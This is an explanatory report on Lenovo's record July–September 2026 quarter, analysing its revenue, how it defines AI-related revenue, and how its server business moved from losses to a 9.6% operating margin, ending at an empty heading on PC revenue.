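# Lenovo's record quarter of July to September 2026 and its $10 billion of AI revenue

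## Lenovo and the results it reported in November 2026

Lenovo Group is a Chinese technology company and the world's largest maker of personal computers. It also makes phones, tablets, servers and storage systems, and has a services business that supports and manages such equipment for customers. On 19 November 2026, Lenovo published its results for July to September 2026. Revenue was $30.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier and its highest for any quarter. Lenovo classed $10.8 billion of that revenue as AI-related. It also reported a net loss of $640 million.

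### From a Beijing research institute to 180 markets

Liu Chuanzhi and ten colleagues from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology started the company in Beijing in 1984 with 200,000 yuan of the institute's money. In English they called it Legend. An early success was an add-on card that let imported PCs handle Chinese characters. Legend also distributed other makers' computers, and in 1990 it released a PC under its own name. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in February 1994. About ten years later, the company wanted to sell abroad but found that other businesses already held the name Legend in many countries, so it adopted the English name Lenovo.

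Much of today's Lenovo comes from two purchases from IBM. In December 2004 Lenovo agreed to buy IBM's PC business, including ThinkPad laptops, for $1.25 billion in cash and shares, and to take on about $500 million of liabilities. Lenovo had sold almost entirely in China until the deal closed in May 2005, which made it the world's third-largest PC maker, with customers and staff on every continent. By 2013 it was the largest.

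The second purchase, in 2014, took Lenovo into data centres on a large scale. It bought IBM's x86 server business, whose servers used the same family of processors as most PCs, at an agreed price of about $2.3 billion. IBM kept its mainframes and the servers built on its own Power chips. The deal closed in October 2014, the same month Lenovo completed its purchase of the phone maker Motorola Mobility from Google for about $2.9 billion. The PC, phone and server businesses in Lenovo's 2026 results grew largely out of these deals.

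Lenovo now has customers in 180 markets. The parent company is incorporated in Hong Kong and has its main listing there, under the stock code 992. American investors can buy depositary receipts, which represent the Hong Kong shares. The Hong Kong listing obliges Lenovo to report under the Hong Kong accounting standards (HKFRS), and the $640 million loss is the result under those standards. Lenovo also publishes its own profit measure, which rose steeply.

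### The fiscal year and the three business groups

Lenovo's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and the year that began in April 2026 is labelled 2026/27. Its second quarter, July to September 2026, is called the September quarter in this report. The third quarter, October to December, includes the Christmas shopping season. Outside analysts sometimes use different labels, as when the market research firm Counterpoint Research calls April to June 2026 "fiscal Q1 2027".

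The company reports its business in three groups:

- The Devices group (Lenovo's name is the Intelligent Devices Group, or IDG) sells PCs, tablets and phones, the phones mostly under the Motorola brand.
- The Server group (Infrastructure Solutions Group, ISG) sells servers, storage and other data centre equipment.
- The Services group (Solutions and Services Group, SSG) sells support contracts, managed services, in which Lenovo runs a customer's equipment for a fee, and IT projects.

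The revenue that Lenovo calls AI-related comes from all three of its groups rather than from a separate AI group. It includes sales of PCs and phones with a chip component for running AI models, servers with the graphics processors (GPUs) that large AI models need, and AI services.

### The September quarter in figures

Legend Holdings (联想控股) counts Lenovo as a subsidiary and files a summary of its results with the Hong Kong exchange on the day they come out. The summary for the September quarter, 联想控股's *关于本公司附属公司联想集团有限公司截至2026年9月30日止六个月之未经审核2026/27年财政年度中期综合业绩公布* (2026), reports revenue of $30,238 million, up from $20,452 million a year earlier. The groups' revenue figures below come from Dina (2026), in *Lenovo results*, and the operating profits of the two larger groups come from 张 (2026), in *联想第二财季营收首破300亿美元，AI服务器储备订单扩大至800亿美元*. The Services group's profit is calculated from its operating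 margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) of 26% and its revenue of $3.1 billion.

| July to September 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices group revenue | $17.4bn | up 15% | $1.2bn |
| Server group revenue | $11.3bn | up 178% | $1.09bn |
| Services group revenue | $3.1bn | up 20% | about $0.8bn |
| Total revenue, after sales between groups | $30.2bn | up 48% | loss of $117m |
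| AI-related revenue (part of the total) | $10.8bn | up 79% | – |
| Adjusted net income | $1.36bn | up 166% | – |
| Net result under HKFRS | loss of $640m | from a profit of $340m | – |

The three groups' revenues add up to $31.8 billion, about $1.6 billion more than the total, because the groups sell to one another. For example, if the Services group provides a customer with PCs for a monthly fee and gets the machines from the Devices group, the Devices group books a sale and the Services group books the fee. Only the fee comes from outside Lenovo, so the company excludes the internal sale from the total. The groups' combined revenue also exceeded the total a year earlier, at about $21.8 billion (calculated from the growth rates) against $20.5 billion.

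By the same calculation, most of the growth came from the Server group, whose revenue rose by about $7.2 billion, from about $4.1 billion a year earlier. The Devices group, still by far the largest, added about $2.3 billion, and the Services group added about half a billion. The Server group's share of the three groups' combined revenue rose from 19% to 36% in the September quarter.

By coincidence, AI-related revenue was also 36% of Lenovo's total. It only partly overlaps with the Server group's revenue, because a good part of it comes from PCs and the group sells many servers without GPUs. AI-related revenue grew by about $4.8 billion over the year while total revenue grew by $9.8 billion, so roughly half of the increase came from products and services that Lenovo does not class as AI.

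Together the groups earned about $3.1 billion, but the company as a whole made an operating loss of $117 million. This is because Lenovo leaves head-office costs and certain accounting items out of the groups' results. This quarter those items included a $1.9 billion loss on warrants, which are rights to buy Lenovo shares at a fixed price. The loss cost no cash in the quarter. Adjusted net income, Lenovo's own measure, excludes that charge and several others. On that measure, Lenovo kept 4.5% of its revenue as profit. A year earlier it had kept 2.5%, or $512 million, according to Lenovo's *Second Quarter Financial Results 2025/26* (2025).

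### Five quarters of revenue

Record revenue had become fairly routine at Lenovo by November 2026. The company's quarterly revenue peaked during the pandemic at about $20.1 billion, in the last quarter of 2021, when people working and studying at home were still buying many PCs. Lenovo did not pass that peak until the September quarter of 2025, when revenue reached $20.5 billion. It reported another record of $22.2 billion for the next quarter, October to December 2025, in its *Third Quarter Financial Results 2025/26* (2026).

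January to March 2026 was the exception, with revenue of about $21.6 billion, a little less than the quarter before. That figure is the full-year revenue in Lenovo's *2025/26 Annual Report*, $83,075 million, minus $39,282 million for the first half and $22.2 billion for the December quarter. PC makers' revenue normally dips at that time of year because the quarter follows the Christmas season and includes the Chinese New Year holiday.

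Revenue then grew faster. Lenovo's *FY2026/27 First Quarter Results Announcement* gives revenue of $26.9 billion for April to June 2026. Counterpoint Research put the rise on the previous quarter at 25%, which fits the $21.6 billion derived for January to March. Revenue rose another 12% in the September quarter to $30.2 billion, the first time Lenovo had exceeded $30 billion in a quarter. Year-on-year growth was 43% in the June quarter and 48% in the September quarter, up from 15% and 18% in the September and December quarters of 2025.

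Lenovo's quarterly revenue grew by nearly $10 billion in a year, and $8.6 billion of that came in the two quarters after March 2026. Two quarters is a short period from which to judge a trend. The results drew attention because a company of this size, selling mostly hardware, seldom grows by half in a year without buying another business.

Net profit fell over the same months. Lenovo earned $1.9 billion for its shareholders in the year to March 2026, 38% more than the year before, but then made net losses of $609 million in the June quarter and $640 million in the September quarter. Warrants contributed heavily to both losses.

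Lenovo's revenue for the half-year from April to September was $57.2 billion, up 46%. Yang Yuanqing, its chairman and chief executive, told reporters on results day that $100 billion for the full fiscal year was now a certainty, as 张 reported. Lenovo took in $43.8 billion in the second half of the previous fiscal year. If it only matches that this year, full-year revenue will be just under $101 billion, which is also the total for its latest four quarters. Lenovo would miss the target only if second-half sales fell from a year earlier, and growth has been speeding up.

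### Against the forecasts

Analysts' average revenue forecast for the quarter was $27.6 billion, according to a Reuters figure cited in InternetUA's *Lenovo збільшила квартальну виручку на 48%* (2026). That would have been about 35% more than a year earlier and barely more than in the June quarter. Lenovo's actual revenue exceeded the forecast by $2.6 billion, or nearly 10%.

The net result, unlike revenue, was worse than analysts had expected. They had forecast a net loss of $38 million, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cited, but the actual loss was about seventeen times as large. The net result also includes the revaluation of the warrants, which can swing by hundreds of millions of dollars from one quarter to the next without any change in sales. Lenovo's shares still fell by more than 5% that day.

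## What Lenovo counts as AI revenue

Hong Kong accounting standards have no category for AI sales, so Lenovo decides what to include in its AI-related revenue. Kitson (2026) called the $10.8 billion total an "AI business" in *Lenovo revenue hits record $30.2bn as AI business tops $10bn*. Most of it probably comes from PCs and phones.

### What the definition covers

Lenovo defines AI revenue in a footnote to its August 2026 filing on the June quarter, with one entry each for devices, servers and services.

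AI devices are "PCs and Smartphones equipped with neural processing unit (NPU)". An NPU is the part of a PC or phone chip that runs AI models on the device, for jobs such as transcribing speech or blurring the background of a video call. Lenovo appears to count the whole price of the device. Lenovo's *Q2FY26 Earnings Announcement* (2025), the slides for the September quarter of 2025, put AI PCs at 33% of PC shipments and AI devices at 36% of the Devices group's revenue. The revenue share could not be that high if Lenovo counted only the chip's value. So if a company pays $1 million for 1,000 laptops with NPUs, the full $1 million would count as AI-related revenue, including the part that paid for screens and keyboards.

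The definition has no minimum speed for the NPU, and a device counts whether or not its owner ever runs an AI model on it. Tablets are not on the list, so none of Lenovo's tablet revenue belongs in the AI total. That revenue rose 65% in the September quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *联想集团Q2营收首破2000亿元，调整后净利润同比增长166%* (2026).

For servers, the footnote lists "Mainstream + GPU / 4-way GPU Servers / 8-Way GPU Servers". These are standard servers with a GPU added and machines designed around four or eight GPUs. Lenovo also sells complete racks with 72 GPUs, which the footnote does not name. The company's August press release, reprinted in Outsourcing Today's *Lenovo delivers strongest quarter in Group history*, gives the shorter definition "GPU Servers", which would cover the racks too. Both definitions exclude storage systems and servers without GPUs, even when the customer is an AI company.

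Lenovo's definition of AI revenue is loosest for services, which it describes as "Services that enable customer to build, scale & manage AI". Lenovo's filing describes a project for an AI cloud provider that combined servers, cooling and installation, and the services in that project easily fit the definition. The filing also describes ready-made AI systems for warehouses and for inspection by robots. It is less clear whether a support contract for an office's AI PCs counts.

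### How the total grows as NPUs become standard

A buyer who chooses a processor for other reasons still gets an NPU if the processor has one. As chip makers add NPUs to more of their processors, Lenovo counts more of its routine sales as AI-related revenue. If a customer replaces a $1,000 laptop that has no NPU with a $1,000 laptop that has one, Lenovo earns the same as it did on the first sale but counts the $1,000 as AI-related revenue instead of other revenue.

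Something close to this happened on a large scale in the year to September 2025. AI PCs rose from 17% to 33% of Lenovo's PC shipments. AI devices rose from 19% to 36% of the Devices group's revenue, which works out at an increase from about $2.6 billion to $5.4 billion. The group's total revenue rose by only $1.6 billion, so its revenue from everything else fell by about $1.3 billion, offsetting nearly half of the increase from AI devices.

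Other PC makers are also shifting to AI PCs. 凤凰网 reported that Lenovo shipped 25.2% of the world's AI PCs and 23.8% of all PCs in the September quarter of 2026. Because the two figures are so close, AI PCs must make up only a slightly larger share of Lenovo's shipments than of the whole market's.

Higher prices also raise the total. In the September quarter of 2026, Lenovo shipped 22% fewer PCs of all kinds than a year earlier but charged more for them on average, and its AI PC revenue grew 48%. If more expensive memory raises the price of an AI PC by $100, the extra $100 counts as AI-related revenue.

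### AI's share of revenue, quarter by quarter

AI-related revenue made up 30% of Lenovo's total in the September quarter of 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. The later shares in the table come from GMT8 Press's *Lenovo Group* (2026) for the December quarter, Lenovo's *4Q & FY25/26 Earnings Announcement* (2026) for the March quarter, Outsourcing Today for the June quarter and 张 for the latest quarter. The first three AI amounts are calculated from the percentages.

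| Quarter | AI share of revenue | AI-related revenue | All other revenue | AI growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 30% | about $6.0bn | about $14.4bn | about 100% |
| October to December 2025 | 32% | about $7.1bn | about $15.1bn | 72% |
| January to March 2026 | 38% | about $8.2bn | about $13.4bn | 84% |
| April to June 2026 | 35% | $9.3bn | $17.6bn | 60% |
| July to September 2026 | 36% | $10.8bn | $19.4bn | 79% |

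Lenovo's *Q4 and Full Year Financial Results 2025/26* (2026) put AI at 33% of revenue for the year to March 2026, or about $27.4 billion. The three calculated quarters, plus about $5.8 billion for April to June 2025, add up to nearly the same amount, $27.2 billion.

AI-related revenue grew by between $1 billion and $1.5 billion in every quarter. Its share of total revenue moved less evenly because it also depends on Lenovo's other sales. The 38% share in January to March 2026 was the highest of the five quarters, partly because other revenue fell by about $1.7 billion after the Christmas season. Other revenue then rose by more than $4 billion in the June quarter, and AI's share dropped to 35% even though AI-related revenue grew.

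### Growth outside the AI total

Revenue outside the AI total rose 35%, from about $14.4 billion to $19.4 billion, and accounted for half of Lenovo's growth. If AI-related revenue had not grown at all, Lenovo would still have reported growth of about 25%.

The June quarter was similar. AI-related revenue rose by about $3.5 billion, which was 43% of the company's growth, and other revenue again rose by about 35%. In the September quarter of 2025, by contrast, AI-related revenue grew by about $3 billion and total revenue by only $2.6 billion, so other revenue fell slightly.

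Much of Lenovo's growth outside the AI total came from servers without GPUs and from storage. The Server group's revenue rose by about $7.2 billion over the year to September 2026, while AI-related revenue from all three groups rose by $4.8 billion. Even if GPU servers had accounted for all of the AI increase, about $2.4 billion of the Server group's growth would fall outside the AI total. The true amount must be larger, because AI PCs and AI services also grew.

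### An estimate of the split between devices and servers

Lenovo's slides for the September quarter of 2025 contain most of the figures needed to split that quarter's $6.0 billion of AI revenue. AI devices brought in 36% of the Devices group's $15.1 billion, or about $5.4 billion. That leaves only about $0.6 billion for GPU servers and AI services together.

*AI服务器储备订单达5300亿元，联想第一大业务要换了？* (凤凰网 and 刘, 2026) gives growth rates for the latest quarter but no dollar amounts. AI PC revenue rose 48%, AI server revenue rose more than 300%, and AI services revenue at least doubled. If AI phones grew as fast as AI PCs, AI devices brought in about $8.0 billion, which leaves about $2.8 billion for servers and services.

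Sales between Lenovo's own groups could change these amounts. The groups sold each other about $1.3 billion of products and services in the September quarter of 2025. Lenovo may include these sales when it calculates AI's share of the Devices group's revenue, but exclude them from the company-wide AI total. If all the internal sales were devices, and AI devices made up 36% of their value, that quarter's AI total would contain about $5.0 billion of devices and $1.1 billion of servers and services. The table shows the range between the two calculations.

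| Estimated AI-related revenue | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs and phones with NPUs | $5.0bn to $5.4bn | $7.4bn to $8.0bn | up 48% (assumed) |
| GPU servers and AI services | $0.6bn to $1.1bn | $2.8bn to $3.4bn | 3.2 to 4.7 times |
| Total | $6.0bn | $10.8bn | up 79% |

On these figures, devices made up between two thirds and three quarters of AI-related revenue. The assumption about phones is the weakest part of the estimate. For instance, if AI phone revenue was $1 billion in the 2025 quarter and then doubled, devices would account for about $0.5 billion more of the latest total, and servers and services for about $0.5 billion less.

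Services probably account for much less of the AI revenue than servers. AI's share of the Services group's revenue doubled over the year, according to 凤凰网, while the group's revenue grew 20%, so AI services revenue rose to about 2.4 times the year-earlier level. If the share rose from 5% to 10%, for example, AI services brought in about $130 million in the 2025 quarter and $310 million in the latest one. GPU servers would then have brought in between $2.4 billion and $3.1 billion.

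These amounts are small beside the Server group's revenue of $11.3 billion. On this estimate, GPU servers supplied no more than about a third of the group's growth, although Dina wrote that AI servers "carry the quarter". Most of the rest came from ordinary servers and storage. GPU servers could have supplied half the growth only if AI devices grew by no more than about 20%, which is unlikely given the 48% rise in AI PCs. InternetUA reported that Lenovo became the world's largest supplier of traditional x86 servers by shipments in the quarter, which also suggests strong sales of ordinary servers.

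### How fast GPU server revenue grew

张, 刘, 凤凰网 and InternetUA all reported that GPU server revenue grew by more than 300%, which means it more than quadrupled. Dina wrote that it had "more than tripled", which most readers would take to mean growth of a little over 200%. The reports do not strictly conflict, since revenue that has quadrupled has also more than tripled, but the 300% figure is better to use because it is more exact.

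It is less certain which earlier sales Lenovo used for comparison. For the June quarter, Lenovo reported that AI server revenue had at least doubled in international markets, but the comparison left out its sales of international GPUs in China a year earlier. Leaving out past sales makes growth look faster. If a company sold $50 million of servers in China and $100 million elsewhere one year, then none in China and $400 million elsewhere the next, its growth would be 300% without the Chinese sales and 167% with them.

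None of the five reports on the September quarter mentions such an exclusion. Lenovo may have dropped it, or the reporters may have left out a footnote. The estimated split fits either possibility. If servers and services together grew 4.7 times, server revenue could have grown 300% with every earlier sale included. If they grew only 3.2 times, the 300% figure probably depends on leaving some earlier sales out of the comparison.

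The 79% growth in total AI-related revenue is better supported. It implies a starting figure of $6.0 billion, which matches, within rounding, the 30% share that Lenovo reported at the time, so Lenovo cannot have left any large group of sales out of the comparison.

### The case for and against the measure

Lenovo counts PCs and phones because it expects much of AI to run on them. Liu Jun, who heads its business in China, told reporters on results day that the company's goal is for 80% of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to come from users' own devices and nearby servers, and only 20% from the cloud. *订单储备环比增长近六成，利润引擎换挡在即* (李, 2026) reported the goal and Yang Yuanqing's reasons for it: privacy and data security, efficiency, and faster responses. If AI develops that way, a PC that can run models itself is AI equipment in much the same sense as a server.

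There are some signs of demand for such PCs. 刘 reported that agent programs such as OpenClaw, which carry out tasks for a user, had already led some people to buy devices. 李 said AI PCs and AI phones had clearly contributed to the Devices group's growth. Revenue from AI devices rose by an estimated $2.4 billion to $2.6 billion over the year, more than the group's whole increase of $2.3 billion, so revenue from its other devices fell. This means some of the AI growth again came from customers buying an AI model in place of an ordinary one.

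Sales of devices with NPUs are also weak evidence of how people use them. Lenovo installs an AI assistant called Tianxi on devices in China, and 凤凰网 reported that about 43% of its PC users were active in an average week of the September quarter. That is a respectable figure for preinstalled software, but more than half did not use the assistant in a typical week, and those who did may not have bought the PC for it.

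The AI total can also keep rising without new demand. By the estimate above, at least $9 billion of the Devices group's quarterly revenue still comes from products outside the AI total. Some of them, such as tablets and accessories, will stay outside under the present definition. If half of the revenue now outside the total moved to PCs and phones with NPUs, AI-related revenue would rise to more than $15 billion, about half of Lenovo's sales, with no increase in total sales.

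The definition may leave out too much of the server business, because a company that trains or runs AI models also needs storage for its data and ordinary servers for the surrounding work, and Lenovo counts neither. Yang attributes the growing demand for infrastructure to AI in general. 李 quoted him as saying that businesses are building their own computing capacity for AI that uses their private data, as well as renting it from cloud companies. Some of the Server group's growth outside the AI total may therefore depend on AI, though Lenovo's figures do not show how much.

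Revenue from GPU servers and AI services is a better measure of what customers spend specifically on AI, because few people buy a GPU server by default. These products made up roughly a tenth of Lenovo's revenue in the September quarter of 2026, up from between 3% and 5% a year earlier. By this narrower measure, AI is a much smaller part of Lenovo than the 36% it reports, but it is growing several times as fast. The narrower measure is also closer to the figures of rivals that report AI server sales separately.

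## How the server business went from losses to $1.1 billion of operating profit

The Server group made an operating profit of $1,091 million in the September quarter on revenue of $11.3 billion. A year earlier it had lost about $33 million on revenue of $4.1 billion. Just over half of the improvement came between the March and June quarters of 2026.

### How a server maker earns money

A server maker passes most of its customers' money on to parts suppliers. The processors usually come from Intel or AMD, the GPUs mostly from Nvidia, and the memory from a few chip companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. The server maker designs the machine around these parts, assembles and tests it, delivers it, and repairs it if it fails.

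In the June quarter, Lenovo's company-wide gross profit, which is sales minus the cost of the products and services sold, was 16.5% of revenue. That figure includes the Services group, whose margins are much higher than those on hardware. Operating profit is roughly what remains of gross profit after expenses such as marketing, administration, and salaries for engineers and sales staff.

GPUs make a server far more expensive but don't necessarily raise its profit per dollar of sales. Suppose an ordinary server costs $17,000 to build and sells for $20,000, while a GPU server costs $285,000 and sells for $315,000. The GPU server earns $30,000 of gross profit, ten times the ordinary server's $3,000, but its gross margin is under 10%, compared with 15% for the ordinary one. The maker also has to fund $285,000 of parts before the customer pays.

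### GPU servers, racks and liquid cooling

A typical large GPU server holds eight GPUs, one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, storage drives and network cards. The GPUs do the heavy arithmetic of an AI model, while the CPUs load data and manage the work. Fast links between the GPUs let them split a model that is too large for one GPU.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 extends this design to a whole rack, a cabinet about two metres tall. It connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs so closely that software can treat the GPUs almost as one large processor. Lenovo was shipping its version in full by the March quarter of 2026, according to the annual report, and planned to release racks with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, in the second half of the year.

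Such a rack draws well over 100 kilowatts, many times as much as a rack of ordinary servers, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Fans cannot blow enough air through the cabinet to remove it. Liquid cooling instead pumps coolant through metal plates directly on the chips, and a liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air. Yang Yuanqing told reporters in November that a data centre could hardly run GPUs without liquid cooling, 李 reported. Lenovo had developed the technology years earlier for supercomputers.

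Cooling also gives a server maker something of its own to sell alongside Nvidia's parts. In its annual report, Lenovo put its capacity at more than 70,000 racks a year, and at more than 11,000 for direct liquid cooling. It also reported that its AI data centre designs achieve a power usage effectiveness below 1.1, meaning that cooling and other overheads use less than 10 watts for every 100 the computers use. Dell and other server makers sell liquid-cooled racks too, so the technology may help Lenovo win orders without letting it charge much more than they do.

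### Cloud companies and enterprises

Lenovo divides its server customers into two types. Cloud service providers (CSPs) buy servers by the thousand and rent out computing. The largest, such as Microsoft and Amazon, are often called hyperscalers. The other type is enterprises and smaller firms, which mostly buy servers for their own use. In the September quarter, revenue from CSPs rose almost 170%, and revenue from enterprises and smaller firms about 200%.

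Based on those growth rates and the 178% rise for the whole group, cloud companies probably supplied between three fifths and three quarters of the group's revenue, or about $7 billion to $8.5 billion. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are rounded, and small changes in them change the result a lot.

Large cloud companies often specify their own servers, down to the layout of the board, and order them in huge numbers. Much of this work goes to original design manufacturers (ODMs), mainly Taiwanese companies such as Quanta, which design and build machines to a customer's requirements and sell them without their own brand. The cloud companies know what the parts cost and can make manufacturers compete on price, so the manufacturers' margins are thin.

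Lenovo calls its approach to cloud companies "ODM+". It designs custom machines as an ODM would, then builds some in its own factories and some through contractors. Yang said supplying cloud companies was a completely different business from selling to enterprises, and that some traditional rivals had given it up. Lenovo stayed, and he now counts it among the world leaders in sales to cloud companies. The approach lets Lenovo buy parts for both kinds of customer together, which helps when memory is scarce. It also requires Lenovo to run factories that need large orders to cover their costs.

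Enterprises usually choose from a catalogue, order fewer machines and want more help. They often buy storage and support at the same time and have less power to push prices down. Lenovo has tried to reduce the cost of these sales by offering pre-tested combinations of hardware and software. In its filing on the June quarter, Lenovo reported faster profit growth and a better margin in this part of the business.

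Both types of customer have been buying ordinary servers as well as GPU servers, partly because of AI agents. An agent looks up data, runs code, calls other programs and checks the results, and CPUs do much of that work. *20年前的百亿并购，救了联想* (后, 2026) reports that, according to Intel, training a leading model takes about one CPU for every eight GPUs, while agents could need one or more CPUs for every GPU. The company databases that agents consult also mostly run on x86 servers.

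IBM, which had sold Lenovo its x86 server business, did not foresee the scale of the shift in spending. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was quoted as saying that customers had suddenly moved money into servers, storage and memory in the last weeks of June 2026.

### From a 2% loss to a 9.6% margin

The server business that Lenovo bought from IBM in 2014 took a long time to pay off. By one estimate, Lenovo's share of the server market was about 5% before the purchase and 15% after it, but a price war with Dell and HPE left little or no profit. The business first made a full-year profit in 2022 but was losing money again by 2025.

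The table covers six quarters of the group's results. Futurum's *Lenovo Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Hybrid AI Mix Gains* gives the revenue for the September quarter of 2025, and the 2026 figures come from Lenovo's filings and 张. The 2025 losses are calculated from later margins and the changes Lenovo reported. The December quarter figures are the full-year figures minus the other three quarters.

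| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about $4.3bn | loss of about $86m | about -2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | $4.1bn | loss of about $33m | about -0.8% |
| October to December 2025 | about $5.2bn | loss of about $10m | about -0.2% |
| January to March 2026 | $5.6bn | profit of $202m | 3.6% |
| April to June 2026 | $8.5bn | profit of $777m | 9.1% |
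| July to September 2026 | $11.3bn | profit of $1,091m | 9.6% |

The margin rose 5.5 percentage points between the March and June quarters but only half a point in the September quarter, although revenue grew by nearly $3 billion both times. Each extra dollar of revenue added about 20 cents of operating profit in the June quarter and about 11 cents in the September quarter.

### Scale and higher prices

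Yang credited the June quarter's result partly to the boom in AI infrastructure and partly to years of investment. He told reporters in August that it was not a windfall. The published figures suggest that most of the improvement came from growth and higher prices.

Growth raises the profit margin because some costs rise more slowly than sales. Lenovo's spending on sales, administration and research rose 20% over the year to the June quarter, while its revenue rose 43%. If the Server group's share of those costs was $600 million in the June quarter of 2025 and also grew 20%, to $720 million, it would have fallen from 14% of the group's revenue to 8.5%. That drop would account for about half of the 11-point rise in the group's margin over the year.

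The other half would have to come from a better gross margin, and there is good evidence of one. Lenovo's overall gross margin rose from 14.7% to 16.5% over the same period, which the company attributes mainly to the Server group. That increase added about $480 million of gross profit in the quarter, while the Server group's operating result improved by about $860 million. Some of the margin gain may still come from scale, because a busier factory spreads its running costs over more machines.

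The 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue between March and June also suggests better pricing or a more profitable mix of products. Lenovo's average gross margin for the year to March was only 15.4%, even with services included, so selling more of the same servers on the old terms could hardly have earned that much after expenses.

Customers were paying more for each machine. The market research firm IDC counted 286,000 x86 servers from Lenovo in the June quarter, up 45.6%, and put the revenue from them at $8.26 billion, up 96%, as reported in 证券时报's *IDC：联想首次登顶全球x86服务器出货量第一*. That is about $28,900 a server, up 35% from $21,500 a year earlier. Some of the increase must reflect more GPUs and larger machines. But Yang said in August that traditional computing was still a larger part of the group's business than AI, 李 reported, so the rising cost of memory probably explains much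 of the increase.

Expensive memory can raise a server maker's profit as well as its costs. If Lenovo kept a 15% gross margin at both average prices, it would earn about $1,100 more on each server for much the same work of selling and assembling it. Scarcity also makes customers less likely to hold out for a discount, and a maker that bought memory before prices rose earns extra when it sells that memory. But if memory becomes cheaper, server prices will fall and Lenovo could be left with stock it bought at peak prices.

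Worldwide server revenue rose 52% in the June quarter, according to 证券时报's *机构：第二季度全球服务器市场收入同比增长52%*, compared with 98% for Lenovo. The rising market explains much of the group's growth, but not all of it.

### Customer mix, restructuring and storage

The shift toward enterprise customers, whose servers usually earn more, contributed little to the improvement. Enterprise sales grew faster than cloud sales in the September quarter, but by the estimate above, cloud companies' share of the group's revenue fell by only two or three points over the year. Even if enterprise margins were ten points higher, that would have added about 0.3 points to the group's margin. In the June quarter, when most of the improvement had already happened, revenue from both types of customer nearly doubled, so the balance hardly changed.

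The mix among cloud customers changed far more. 凤凰网 reported that revenue from two categories Lenovo calls AI Cloud and Scale Cloud was more than 22 times its year-earlier level. Newer AI cloud providers have less bargaining power than the hyperscalers and often want Lenovo to install the equipment, which should help Lenovo's margins. But they mainly buy GPU systems, and much of the price goes to Nvidia.

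Restructuring probably made a modest contribution. Lenovo took $285 million of one-time restructuring charges in the year to March 2026. These cannot be in the Server group's results, because the group lost only about $86 million in the first quarter of that year, came close to breaking even in the next two, and made a profit in the fourth. If some of the restructuring concerned servers, the savings would improve the group's margin while the cost appeared elsewhere in Lenovo's accounts. Even if the annual savings equaled the whole $285 million charge, they would come to about $71 million a quarter, or 0.6% of the group's latest revenue.

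Storage may matter more in future. In early April 2026 Lenovo completed its purchase of Infinidat, an Israeli company that makes high-end storage systems for customers such as banks and hospitals. Yang put gross margins in storage at 60% to 70%, far above those on servers, because much of the value is in software the maker owns. Winston Cheng, Lenovo's finance chief, blamed Lenovo's smaller storage business for most of the gap between its margin and Dell's.

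Infinidat probably caused little of the jump in the Server group's margin, although it joined Lenovo at about the same time. The 5.5-point rise in the June quarter was worth about $470 million of operating profit. At a gross margin of 65%, Infinidat would have needed more than $700 million of sales in the quarter to earn that much, even if it had spent nothing on staff or research. It has grown quickly since. Cheng said the business had more than doubled, and *Lenovo meldet Rekordquartal* (Fryba, 2026) reported that it had a record September quarter.

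Each extra dollar of revenue added less profit in the September quarter, which may be an early sign that more GPU sales will lower the margin. If the group added $3 billion of quarterly revenue at an operating margin of 5%, its profit would rise by $150 million but its overall margin would fall from 9.6% to about 8.7%. More storage and enterprise sales would raise the margin.

### First place in x86 servers

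Lenovo announced in November that it had become the world's largest supplier of x86 servers by shipments. 凤凰网 reported that the company's share was 16%, up six points from a year earlier, and that it ranked second in servers of all kinds. Neither 凤凰网 nor Fryba named the firm that measured the share.

The most likely source of the ranking is IDC, which put Lenovo first for April to June 2026, the first time since the purchase from IBM. IDC published that result on 15 September, eleven weeks after the quarter ended. On the same timetable, its figures for July to September would not appear until mid-December. Lenovo's November claim therefore probably refers to the June quarter, although several reports attributed it to the September quarter.

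The 16% is harder to trace. If it is Lenovo's share of the x86 shipments IDC counted, the whole market was about 1.8 million servers in the June quarter. A 10% share a year earlier would imply a market of nearly 2 million, so worldwide shipments would have fallen while spending on servers rose by half. A memory shortage could cause that. But the 16% may also come from a different measure, since Fryba gave it as Lenovo's share of traditional servers and reported the x86 ranking separately.

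Lenovo's first place by shipments shows that it won customers as well as raising prices. Its shipments rose by nearly half in a year when parts were scarce. The ranking does not mean Lenovo was also first by revenue, because a small office server and an eight-GPU machine each count as one shipment.

### Where the servers go

Lenovo reports growth by region only for the whole company, not for servers separately. In the June quarter, revenue rose 58% in the Americas and 53% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, compared with 28% in the rest of Asia-Pacific and 25% in China. Revenue from devices grew 27% worldwide, so the two faster-growing regions probably bought most of the additional servers.

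Lenovo's comments on the regions support this. In the year to March, it singled out GPU demand in the Americas, and it has since expanded a site in North Carolina that builds equipment for hyperscalers and enterprises. Its European projects include an AI data centre in Iceland for Nscale, an AI cloud provider. In China, Lenovo reported record June-quarter revenue from enterprises and smaller firms, and better server profitability.

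Export controls are one reason for the difference. Lenovo left GPU sales in China out of its June-quarter comparison. Those sales were evidently large enough in the spring of 2025 to distort the comparison, and they must have shrunk or stopped since then.

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It began to allow H20 sales again that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications for the stronger H200 case by case, with conditions on testing and volume. Exports to China of the newer Blackwell chips used in the GB300 rack were still not allowed.

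Under the January 2026 rules, Lenovo could sell ordinary servers to most Chinese customers and might obtain licences for some older GPU models, but it could not sell them its most advanced racks. Even with a licence, Lenovo might not make a sale, because the Chinese authorities have pressed companies to use Chinese chips. Since October 2023, the licence requirement has also covered many data centres outside China whose parent company is based there.

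Lenovo lists export controls among its main business risks because they can cut it off from customers and suppliers. So far, demand elsewhere has more than made up for the lost Chinese GPU sales. The Server group grew 98% in the June quarter, even though the year-earlier total still included those sales.

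## How PC revenue rose while shipments fell

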